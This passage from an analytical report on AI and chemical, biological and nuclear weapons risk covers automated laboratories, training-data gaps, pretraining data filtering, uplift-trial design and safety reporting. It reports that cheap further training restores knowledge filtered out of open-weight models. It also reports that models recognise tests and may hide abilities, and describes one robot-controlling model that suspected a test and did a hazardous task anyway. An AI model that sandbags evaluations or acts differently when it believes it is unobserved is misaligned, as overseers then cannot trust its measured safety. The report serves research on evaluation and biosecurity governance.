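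The calculation assumes that AI speeds up only one part of the work and that the parts are done one after another. Bajema and Zarka think AI combined with 3D printing and robotics might shorten other parts of a nuclear programme too, especially for countries new to the field. States with mature arsenals have already optimised their designs and would gain less.

Experts can make this error too. Before the laboratory trial, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of beginners would complete the main tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Hong and colleagues report that the actual figures were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but the forecasters clearly expected too much of both groups. Specialists in a fast-moving field may overrate AI, and nuclear specialists may underrate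 it, because both expect change to continue at the pace they are used to.

### Laboratories that run themselves

How long an assessment stays valid depends largely on how quickly the obstacles it describes could disappear. Better models can supply missing information within months, but they don't directly weaken controls on nuclear material, which depend on guards, inspectors and governments. The need for practical laboratory skill falls between these two, because machines could take over some of the work.

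The fullest recent account for chemistry is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers. It distinguishes two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment, so the customer never handles the materials. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one, so experiments can continue with little human involvement.

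Cloud laboratories are already sold commercially, by subscription or per use. The OPCW report cites a RAND count of 15 organisations offering them in April 2025. Self-driving laboratories are moving from custom-built research systems towards standard modules that other laboratories can reuse. The advisers found that automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research, but that the field is "rapidly professionalising".

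If a machine does the practical work, a customer needs less tacit knowledge, the lack of which has long held back people trying to make highly toxic chemicals. Authorities may also have less to notice, because they have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, and a remote customer may buy neither.

However, a remote customer of an automated laboratory depends on a company that can check their identity, screen their requests and record every instruction, while someone working in a private laboratory faces no such checks. Whether automation makes misuse easier overall therefore depends on how consistently providers carry out these checks. OPCW advisers recommend that the organisation engage with providers and monitor the field.

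Automation is also unlikely to remove every practical obstacle at once. Bajema and Zarka judged in 2025 that automated chemistry lagged behind automated biology because complex reactions and safety requirements kept people involved. In biology, they thought containment rules and the variability of living things would limit what cloud laboratories could do. They also expected automation to create new kinds of tacit knowledge, since people must learn to run the machines. Cloud laboratories are built for experiments and do not provide large-scale production, weaponisation or delivery.

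### Robots that general-purpose models control

Robots that can work in an ordinary laboratory would weaken the skill barrier further, because their users would not need a specialised facility. Progress has been quick, at least in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for a model it released in November 2026, lists a top score of 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test. The other scores listed for that test range from 27.6% to 39.4%.

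A simulated robot doesn't spill anything, and a simulation may leave out some of the ways real equipment varies. A success rate of about 65% would also be far too low for long procedures. If a robot succeeded at each of ten steps 65% of the time, it would complete all ten only about once in 75 attempts. At 95% per step, it would complete them about 60% of the time. Robots could therefore seem useless for laboratory work for years, then become useful quite suddenly once they are reliable enough at each step. An assessor who looked only at completed procedures would get little warning of this change.

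### Which of the 2025 limits still hold?

In September 2025, Bajema and Zarka said there were several things AI could not do, but that this might change quickly, for example if models came to match human knowledge in every field. Fifteen months later, their claims about materials and production have held up better than their claims about what beginners can learn.

| Statement in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Reason |
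|---|---|---|
| AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium | Holds | The obstacle is material and industrial plant, which better models do not supply |
| Having a design is different from being able to produce it | Holds | Automated laboratories help with experiments more than with production at scale |
| AI cannot supply an experienced technician's dexterity | Holds for now, but weakening | Scores in simulated robotics are rising, and cloud laboratories already do some manual work for customers |
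| AI cannot teach practical expertise | Too strong | In the laboratory trial, AI appeared to help beginners with one hands-on task, growing cells |
| People who need AI for basic questions probably cannot carry out the answers | Too strong as a general rule | Many beginners in the same trial learned to grow cells, with or without AI |

The last two rows rest on a single trial in a fully equipped laboratory, which used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. They are enough to reject the claim that beginners simply cannot do this work, but they don't establish that beginners can manage a whole project. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded, so experts had overestimated this barrier even without considering AI.

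Newer evidence gives some support to Bajema and Zarka's doubt that AI can match judgement built up through trial and error. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game and showed little sign of improving with experience. This suggests that missing facts were not the only reason AI fell short of such judgement, though a board game is very different from laboratory work and the result is already several months old.

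### Making an assessment repeatable

OPCW advisers concluded that no single, time-limited assessment can be enough, and recommended periodic reviews. Bajema and Zarka also want researchers to establish a baseline for many models and test them frequently. To be comparable, repeated assessments need fixed tasks, a dated model, a stated expiry date and a schedule for retesting.

Fixed tasks let an analyst attribute a change in results to the AI rather than to the test. But Epoch AI finds that standard AI tests tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models score too highly for the test to measure further improvement. The usual remedy is to add harder tasks before the old ones saturate and to run some models on both sets. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the statistics behind this, which come from school examinations, where examiners compare pupils who sat different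 papers.

Tests can also be too hard. Hong and colleagues had to relax some of their criteria because so few beginners met them. They also recorded how far each person got through the intermediate steps, which can show progress even when hardly anyone finishes. A repeat of the study should keep the same steps and pass marks.

An assessment should record the exact version of the model, the date, any tools connected to it and whether its safeguards were on. It should also record how much practice the users had, because people may get better at using AI even if the model stays the same. In the laboratory trial, the safeguards were off and participants had four hours of training.

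For the expiry date, an assessor could decide how much improvement in AI a result can tolerate and divide that by the current rate:

*Shelf life in years = tolerated movement in index points ÷ points gained per year*

If the assessor accepts seven points of change, a result stays valid for six months at the current rate of 14 points a year, compared with fourteen months at the earlier rate of six. If the six months began with the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the laboratory trial's result would have expired on 7 February 2026, eleven days before it was published. The seven-point limit is arbitrary, and only retesting can establish how much change alters the result. Some events should also end a result's validity early, such as the release of a much better biology tool or a cheap new laboratory service.

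An eight-week trial with 153 people is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. A more practical schedule would be short tests of a model's advice at each major release, and a full trial every year or two to check whether the short tests still predict what people can do. Obstacles that change slowly, such as access to fissile material, need review less often.

Each full trial should include a new comparison group, because the alternative to AI, searching the internet, is changing too. To create an internet-only group, Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display. Comparison with such a group still isolates what AI adds, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI.

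Expert surveys also need expiry dates, especially for nuclear weapons, where assessments have to rely heavily on judgement. Bajema and Zarka's study looks five to ten years ahead. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year, they would gain 70 points in the first five years, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and the best model of June 2026.

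## What data can AI learn from in each field?

Progress in AI helps some fields more than others, because a model learns a subject mainly from data about it. In training, a program hides part of each example, the model predicts the missing part, and the program adjusts the model to reduce its errors. Language models learn this way from words, and protein models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. After training on millions of examples, a protein model can identify sequences that resemble those in nature.

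Bajema and Zarka's central argument is that today's AI can help directly with a piece of weapons work only if someone has turned that work into digital data, and that the quality of the data usually matters more than the algorithm. A general-purpose model is trained on some material about almost everything, but nobody can build a specialised tool until someone has collected enough of the one kind of scientific record it depends on.

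The kind of data matters as well as the amount. To learn how changing one of a protein's building blocks affects it, a laboratory has to make the altered protein and measure how it behaves, because the sequence alone does not show this. These measurements, which biologists call functional data, are much scarcer than sequences. ProteinGym, a public collection for testing protein models, has 217 sets of such measurements, and only 31 cover viral proteins.

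Specialised tools have improved quickly where data are plentiful. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one in a thousand proteins that scientists designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. Kaelber, who engineers viruses, considers specialised tools more important than chatbots for designing biological molecules.

### Open, private and secret data

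Biology and chemistry have large open databases that anyone can use to train a model. Nuclear physics does too, but its databases cover the science rather than the weapons.

| Field | Open database | Contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Protein Data Bank | Measured structures of proteins and other biological molecules | More than 200,000 |
| Biology | AlphaFold Protein Structure Database | AI predictions of protein structures | More than 200 million |
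| Chemistry | PubChem | Chemical compounds | More than 100 million |
| Chemistry | Tox21 | Chemicals with results from automated toxicity tests | About 10,000 |
| Nuclear | EXFOR | Experiments on nuclear reactions | More than 20,000 |

The sizes are not directly comparable, since an entry in EXFOR is a whole experiment and an entry in PubChem is a single compound. But within chemistry, they show that scientists know much less about what compounds do than about which ones exist. PubChem has roughly 10,000 compounds for each one that Tox21, a US government programme, has tested. Other toxicity data exist, but no collection comes close to covering every known compound.

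Biologists also share genomes. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) lists several public collections used to train Evo 2, a DNA model. However, Bajema and Zarka report that companies are keeping more biological data to themselves while public databases face funding cuts. If this continues, the best biology models may belong to a few firms. Access would then be easier to control, but outsiders would find it harder to assess what the models can do.

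Bajema and Zarka judge chemical data more accessible. Besides lists of molecules, chemists have open records of how to turn one molecule into another, including a collection of more than a million reactions from US patents.

The basic physics of nuclear weapons is published, but governments classify the details of weapon design. A general-purpose model therefore learns little beyond textbook material. Classification also makes it hard for outside testers to check what a model has learned.

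For both biological and chemical weapons, open data are most plentiful for early research and scarcest for weaponisation. Civilian laboratories study pathogens to treat disease and chemicals to make useful products, but almost nobody outside a weapons programme needs to turn either into a weapon. Bajema and Zarka conclude that little relevant data exist to help AI with weaponising a biological agent. The same reasoning applies to chemical agents, and states that once ran weapons programmes keep many of their records secret.

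### Does a lack of data keep AI's effect small?

Many specialists infer from these gaps that AI will change weapons programmes only slightly. They reason that AI needs plenty of relevant data, and that the data on weapons are either secret or were never collected. A model trained without these data will give unreliable help, and most people who want a weapon have no way to obtain the missing data.

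This argument does not apply to much of the early research on biological weapons, because the relevant data are public. It is more persuasive for weaponisation and nuclear design, but it has exceptions there too.

States can train models on their own secret records, which would add to the advantage that Bajema and Zarka expect technically strong states to have. But the states with the best nuclear data have mature designs and need the help least. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, while a country seeking its first weapon has more to learn and far fewer records. Secret data could make a larger difference in biology and chemistry, where a state can run new experiments in an ordinary-looking laboratory without an explosion that other countries would detect.

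Simulation can also produce data that nobody has measured. The AlphaFold database, for example, holds 200 million protein structures predicted by a model that learned from fewer than 200,000 measured ones. But a model trained on simulated data also learns the simulation's mistakes, so its results have to be checked against reality. Physicists understand nuclear reactions well enough to simulate them in detail, and the United States has relied heavily on simulation since it stopped nuclear testing. A newcomer could run simulations too, but would have no test results to check them against. In biology, nobody can yet simulate a whole infection reliably. Simulation therefore makes up for missing data most in the nuclear field, but AI still cannot supply the fissile material a weapon needs.

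Secret records can also leak, although a leak cannot reveal data that no one has collected. Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear-armed states give thieves more to steal as they digitise their design information and connect AI to their weapons systems, and that AI could help with the theft. A single break-in could end decades of secrecy about a design. The thieves' own experts could read the files without AI, but AI could also search and explain them, which would help most if the thieves had few experts.

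The last exception, and the hardest to assess, is that a model might not need weapons data at all if it could work out the missing parts from general science. A person who understands yeast and heat can work out a good deal about baking without a recipe, though not how a particular oven behaves. Finding out how far AI can do the same will partly require experiments.

### What happened when researchers removed the data

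Researchers can train two otherwise identical models, one with hazardous material in its data and one without, and compare them. If general science were enough to make up for the missing material, the two models would perform about equally.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text from a model's training data that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about CBRN weapons. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The effect is small in absolute terms, partly because even the unfiltered model knew little. The paper reports only one combined score for the hazardous questions, so the experiment cannot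 show whether missing data matter more for one type of weapon than another.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect on knowledge related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the training documents. They also tested the models more carefully. Always picking the longest answer gave the right answer to 46% of the standard questions, so they kept only questions that were harder to guess. In one version of the test, models trained on the filtered text did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up.

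This is good evidence that a small model does not reconstruct missing facts from general biology. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and had not been trained to reason step by step. A leading model of late 2026 might reconstruct more of those facts.

The filtered models also answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed knowledge from the models but not their ability to use information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who could find the passage could often read it without AI, so the extra help might be limited.

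For specialised tools, the early evidence came from models whose developers had chosen to leave out viral data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. It became better at predicting human viral sequences after researchers trained it further on some of the missing data. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much ability the filter had removed.

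Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for another kind of protein model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how closely each model's ranking of mutations by predicted effect matched the ranking from laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

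Among the unfiltered models, the largest scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins. Among models that had never seen a viral protein, the difference was 0.071, or 36% as large (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally with size. General knowledge of proteins therefore carried over only partly to viruses.

The loss varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. Most of it came from one family, and there was almost none for some others. The unfiltered models were best at predicting that one family's proteins, so they had more ability to lose. A filter may therefore look weak because the model was never very good at the task.

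Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after less than $80 of computing time. The smaller models cost far less to restore, so Maiwald and colleagues think the expense might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much training would cost only about $50 for someone who already had suitable text. By that estimate, filtering is a weak barrier whenever the removed data are public, as most viral protein data are.

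Restoring a model requires its weights, the file of parameters it runs on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most biological AI tools are open-weight, which means anyone can download this file. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that some developers have used filtering to justify publishing their weights. For specialised biology models, the results of Maiwald and colleagues make filtering hard to accept as the only justification.

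Outsiders often cannot tell how much companies filter the training data of general-purpose models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies reveal very little about their training data. Assessors may therefore be wrong to assume that a model lacks certain knowledge.

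These experiments partly support the scarce-data argument, because models lost ability when the data were missing. None of them measured the ability to cause harm or tested nuclear or chemical knowledge separately. It is still unknown how far general science can make up for missing weapons data in those fields.

### Proposals to restrict biological data

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, argues that leaving data out of a model achieves little if other people can download the same data and train the model on it. Pannu thinks that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

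Controls on data to keep AI from helping to develop biological weapons gained support around a 2025 conference that marked 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, sets out a detailed scheme. A longer version by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels.

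| Level | Type of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Measurements of how animal viruses survive and cross between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
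| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment, sending their programs to the data instead of downloading it. Staff would check the results before release. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. An independent US board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The restrictions would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for pathogens causing a serious outbreak.

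The outbreak exception may be the hardest part to get right. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay in *Science* by a University of Virginia scientist, examines how the scheme would have worked in January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early work on how the virus enters cells might have fallen under the stricter levels. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The essay supports the proposal overall but calls for exceptions that apply without a committee's decision.

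Scientists also have reason to expect delays at other times. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that US committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months, and that researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions. They propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The data are hard to divide into safe and dangerous because the same information can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, as a Google DeepMind researcher observed (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Kaelber expects biological AI to produce cures before harm, and argues that any restraint must account for those benefits.

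Even a smoothly run scheme might not achieve much, because it would not restrict data that are already public, and those were enough to restore the protein models. Its value depends on future data being much more useful for misuse than what is already online. The scheme also assumes that functional data matter most, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If such models keep improving, the scheme's levels would need revision.

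Two findings by Maiwald and colleagues favour narrow controls. In one size of model, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data) caused only about 1.6 times as much loss as removing proteins from human-infecting viruses alone (0.11%). Models also lost ability mostly on the families whose data were missing. But this also means that restricting one family's data would do little to limit what a model can do with others. Maiwald and one of the senior researchers on the experiment also helped write the data-level proposal, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

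Any national scheme would also depend on other countries, since a laboratory abroad could publish data that an American one had to protect. The proposal's supporters told Lawfare that most of the data in the higher levels come from the United States. American rules could therefore cover much of the new data at first, but Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme will last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

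## Why can AI's effect on weapons not be tested directly?

The experiments with filtered data measured what models know. The most direct way to measure how much that knowledge would help someone build a weapon would be an uplift trial with real weapons. Researchers would recruit people who wanted to build one, randomly assign them to a group with an AI model or a group with only an internet search engine, and count the working weapons each group built. Random assignment would make the groups similar in skill and determination, so a large difference in the count would be due to the AI.

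Nobody could responsibly run a direct trial, because each success would produce a weapon, and even the participants who failed would learn more about how to make one. The trial would also be illegal for all three kinds of weapon, though the law works differently for each.

### What the law forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Members must prevent such work on their territory, and many have made it a crime. Protective research is legal, so a laboratory may study a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine. A test that helped beginners make a weapon would be much harder to justify as protective, even if its organisers only wanted to measure a risk.

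The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments make small amounts of chemical warfare agents to test gas masks and other protection, within strict limits and under international inspection. But it requires members to criminalize the activities it prohibits, which would rule out a trial in which volunteers tried to make a weapon.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats the design of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", whoever worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists. In 1979 the US government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had not used classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The same restriction could apply to a private researcher whose test led an AI model to work out design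 details from public science.

Legal uncertainty also discourages research that is not clearly illegal. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish their findings, may unintentionally break national security laws or the two treaties. A university lawyer who is unsure whether a study is legal will probably advise against it.

Even a lawful study can create an information hazard. If a trial found that AI helped most with one step on one route to a weapon, an attacker could learn from the published result where to use AI. Researchers therefore leave out details that other scientists would need to check the work. Governments also classify much of the relevant evidence, especially on how states use AI.

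### What researchers test instead

Researchers are forbidden to test directly whether AI helps people build these weapons, so they use four main substitutes: knowledge tests, harmless laboratory tasks, written plans and expert opinion. None of these measures success at building a weapon, and they can be wrong in different ways.

Knowledge tests measure how well a model answers questions. They are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them on the next model, but they leave out the person who would have to use the answers. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems in virology procedures. Yet beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial who had access to o3 were no more likely to complete the main tasks than people without AI. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner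 may not know what to ask.

The format of a test can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's developers used a harder version, in which a model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

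Knowledge tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for establishing one. If a model fails easy questions about a subject even when testers have tried hard to get good answers from it, it probably cannot guide someone through the work. A high score does not show whether a person could use those answers successfully in practice.

Researchers can test people on harmless laboratory tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, that use skills similar to those a weapon would require. These proxy tasks can measure manual skill, which a written test cannot, but researchers have to decide which parts of a real project to include. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and by splitting the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. However, they also made it harder by setting a time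 limit and banning participants from studying the tasks outside the four-hour sessions. It is therefore unclear whether the success rates were too high or too low as a guide to real projects.

A proxy task also usually covers just one route to a weapon. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift trials for the RAND study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. One pointed out that finding no uplift on the tested route does not rule out uplift on others.

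Written plans can cover a whole project, including steps that nobody is allowed to carry out. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants planned attacks for all four CBRN fields, and experts who did not know which plans had involved AI estimated their chances of success. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan, and another expert joined them when scores differed widely. This makes the grades more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because nobody can carry out the plans to see which would work, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are projections. A clear, complete plan may also impress a grader even if its author could not follow it, and AI is good at producing clear text. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) considered planning on paper a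 highly dubious substitute for a real attempt.

Expert opinion needs no experiment, so it can cover any weapon and any future model, but it is also the hardest to check. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran a pilot, yet planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far above what they then observed. Specialists can be this wrong about students doing harmless laboratory work, so their estimates for secret weapons programmes deserve wide margins of error.

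### Which substitutes suit which weapon

| Substitute | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Many tests exist | Fewer tests exist | Mostly limited to public science, unless a government takes part |
| Harmless laboratory task | Close equivalents | Partial equivalents | No close equivalent |
| Written plan | Possible | Possible | Possible for some steps, such as smuggling material |
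| Expert opinion | Possible | Possible | Possible, but secrecy limits what experts can say |

Biology is the easiest of the three fields to test because harmless organisms need much of the same handling as dangerous ones. Someone who can keep cells alive and free of contamination for a harmless virus has learned a skill that also applies to dangerous ones.

In chemistry, a volunteer can make a harmless compound using ordinary reactions, but this test leaves out the danger of making a real weapon. A beginner who succeeds with the harmless compound might fail, or give up, when trying to make a weapon.

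No harmless substance can stand in for fissile material, because the chain reaction that makes it useful in a weapon also makes it dangerous. Researchers could test related skills such as precise machining or computer simulation, but a lack of these skills is not what stops most groups. Gupta and colleagues asked participants in their nuclear exercise to plan how to smuggle material, not how to build a weapon.

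A comparison between weapons may therefore compare a laboratory result for biology with a written exercise for nuclear smuggling. If AI appears to help more with one than the other, the difference between the tests could be the reason.

### How many people a trial needs

Even a good proxy task will miss AI's effect if too few people attempt it. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

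*People per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. The first means a 5% chance of a false positive when the AI model makes no difference, and the second means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size.

To detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes 7.85 × 0.4 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 people per group. AI doubles the success rate in both cases, but the smaller gap is much harder to distinguish from chance.

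Few trials are large enough to detect a small difference in success rates between people with and without AI. The median number of participants was 110 across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. If a trial of that size were split evenly and 5% of the group without AI succeeded, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to at least about 23%, more than four times as high.

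Even if law and ethics allowed a trial in which groups tried to build real weapons with and without AI, it would be impractical for measuring the rare successes that matter most. If one group in 1,000 could build a weapon without AI, and AI doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 groups with AI and as many without it to detect the change reliably.

Low success rates also mean that a trial can miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the 6.6% success rate they observed without AI, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

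In this trial, the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. This range is more informative than the verdict. It provides little evidence on whether AI helped somewhat, but it makes a fivefold increase very unlikely for those models, participants and tasks.

Statistical significance can mislead even more when analysts compare weapons. Suppose two trials each have 100 people per group and a 20% success rate without AI. With AI, success rises to 34% on a chemical task, a statistically significant increase, and to 30% on a biological task, which is not significant. The two effects differ by only four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the trials give almost no evidence that the fields differ. An analyst who looked only at which result was significant might still conclude that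 AI helps with chemistry but not with biology.

### Who takes part, and how hard they try

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use people who resemble them in some ways. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates from the Boston area. McCaslin and colleagues warn that other convenient groups may be even less suitable. An AI company's employees may be more technically skilled than most attackers, and people with security clearances may already know too much.

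Volunteers may also be less persistent than a committed attacker, who might continue for years. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. On the other hand, the volunteers had a safe workplace and no reason to fear arrest.

Larger rewards can bring participants' motivation closer to an attacker's, but they also give people in the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly. Anyone in an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, whereas a patient given a placebo in a drug trial usually cannot get the real drug. Secret use makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

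Participants also know whether they have AI, which can affect how hard they try and how much they trust its advice. Researchers can hide this from graders but not from participants. Some participants do not use all of a model's features. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the mistake.

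### Safeguards on or off

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers. Testing a model with these safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user would get, while testing it with them off estimates what someone could get by defeating them or stealing the model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past them. The laboratory trial ran with such filters off, so blocked replies do not explain its weak results.

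Safeguards can also change during a study. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests, even though its name hadn't changed. In a three-month trial, people who started late could in effect be using a different model from those who started early. Access to a fixed version would solve this, but the company that runs the model must agree to provide it.

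### Models that recognise a test

Many models can now tell a test from ordinary use, so they may behave differently when tested. A model might look safer than it is by answering badly to hide an ability, or by refusing a dangerous request that it would have answered for a real user.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real conversations. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest was its best at telling the two apart.

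The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, has some evidence on behaviour. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% otherwise. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the model may have been more likely to suspect a test when the danger was obvious. In one case, it reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous task anyway.

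An AI model is probably more likely to recognise that it is being tested in a knowledge test about weapons than in a long, expensive laboratory trial, although nobody seems to have checked this for weapons. A list of expert questions about dangerous biology looks like an exam, while a beginner's confused messages over several weeks look more like ordinary use.

### What gets published

Researchers do not publish every result. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

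Some findings go unpublished, and it is unclear which way this biases the public record. A careful team would withhold a finding that AI helps a great deal with a dangerous step, so the published studies may be too reassuring. But in many sciences, studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished, and the same pattern here would make AI look more dangerous than it is.

Published results can also leave out what readers need to interpret them. AI companies usually describe their safety tests in a report released with a new model. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a standard for these reports. Its 28 criteria cover what a test is meant to measure, how the testers graded it, which version of the model they used, whether safeguards were on, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Under STREAM, if a detail is too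 dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 23 criteria, seven of which none of the reports met, even in part. All three reports lacked sample questions, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best, and a clear statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

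Gaps in AI companies' reports affect what readers can conclude. Anthropic's report gave results for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of the questions, so outsiders could not tell whether they tested memory or planning. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's earlier models, so readers saw a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest.

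Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse at the time. The reports are now more than a year and a half old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. But the first version of STREAM covers only knowledge tests in chemistry and biology. It does not cover uplift trials or nuclear risks, and secrecy already makes nuclear results the hardest to check.

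## What do the tests in biology show?

Researchers have run more trials of AI help in biology than in chemistry or nuclear work, and the results seem to contradict each other. People with AI write better plans for making a biological weapon and answer many more expert questions correctly, but in the laboratory they have so far done only slightly better than people without it, if at all.

### Questions that defeat most virologists

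The best-known written test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio developed with others. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and asks for practical help. In the hardest format, a person or model scores only by selecting every true statement from a list and no false ones.

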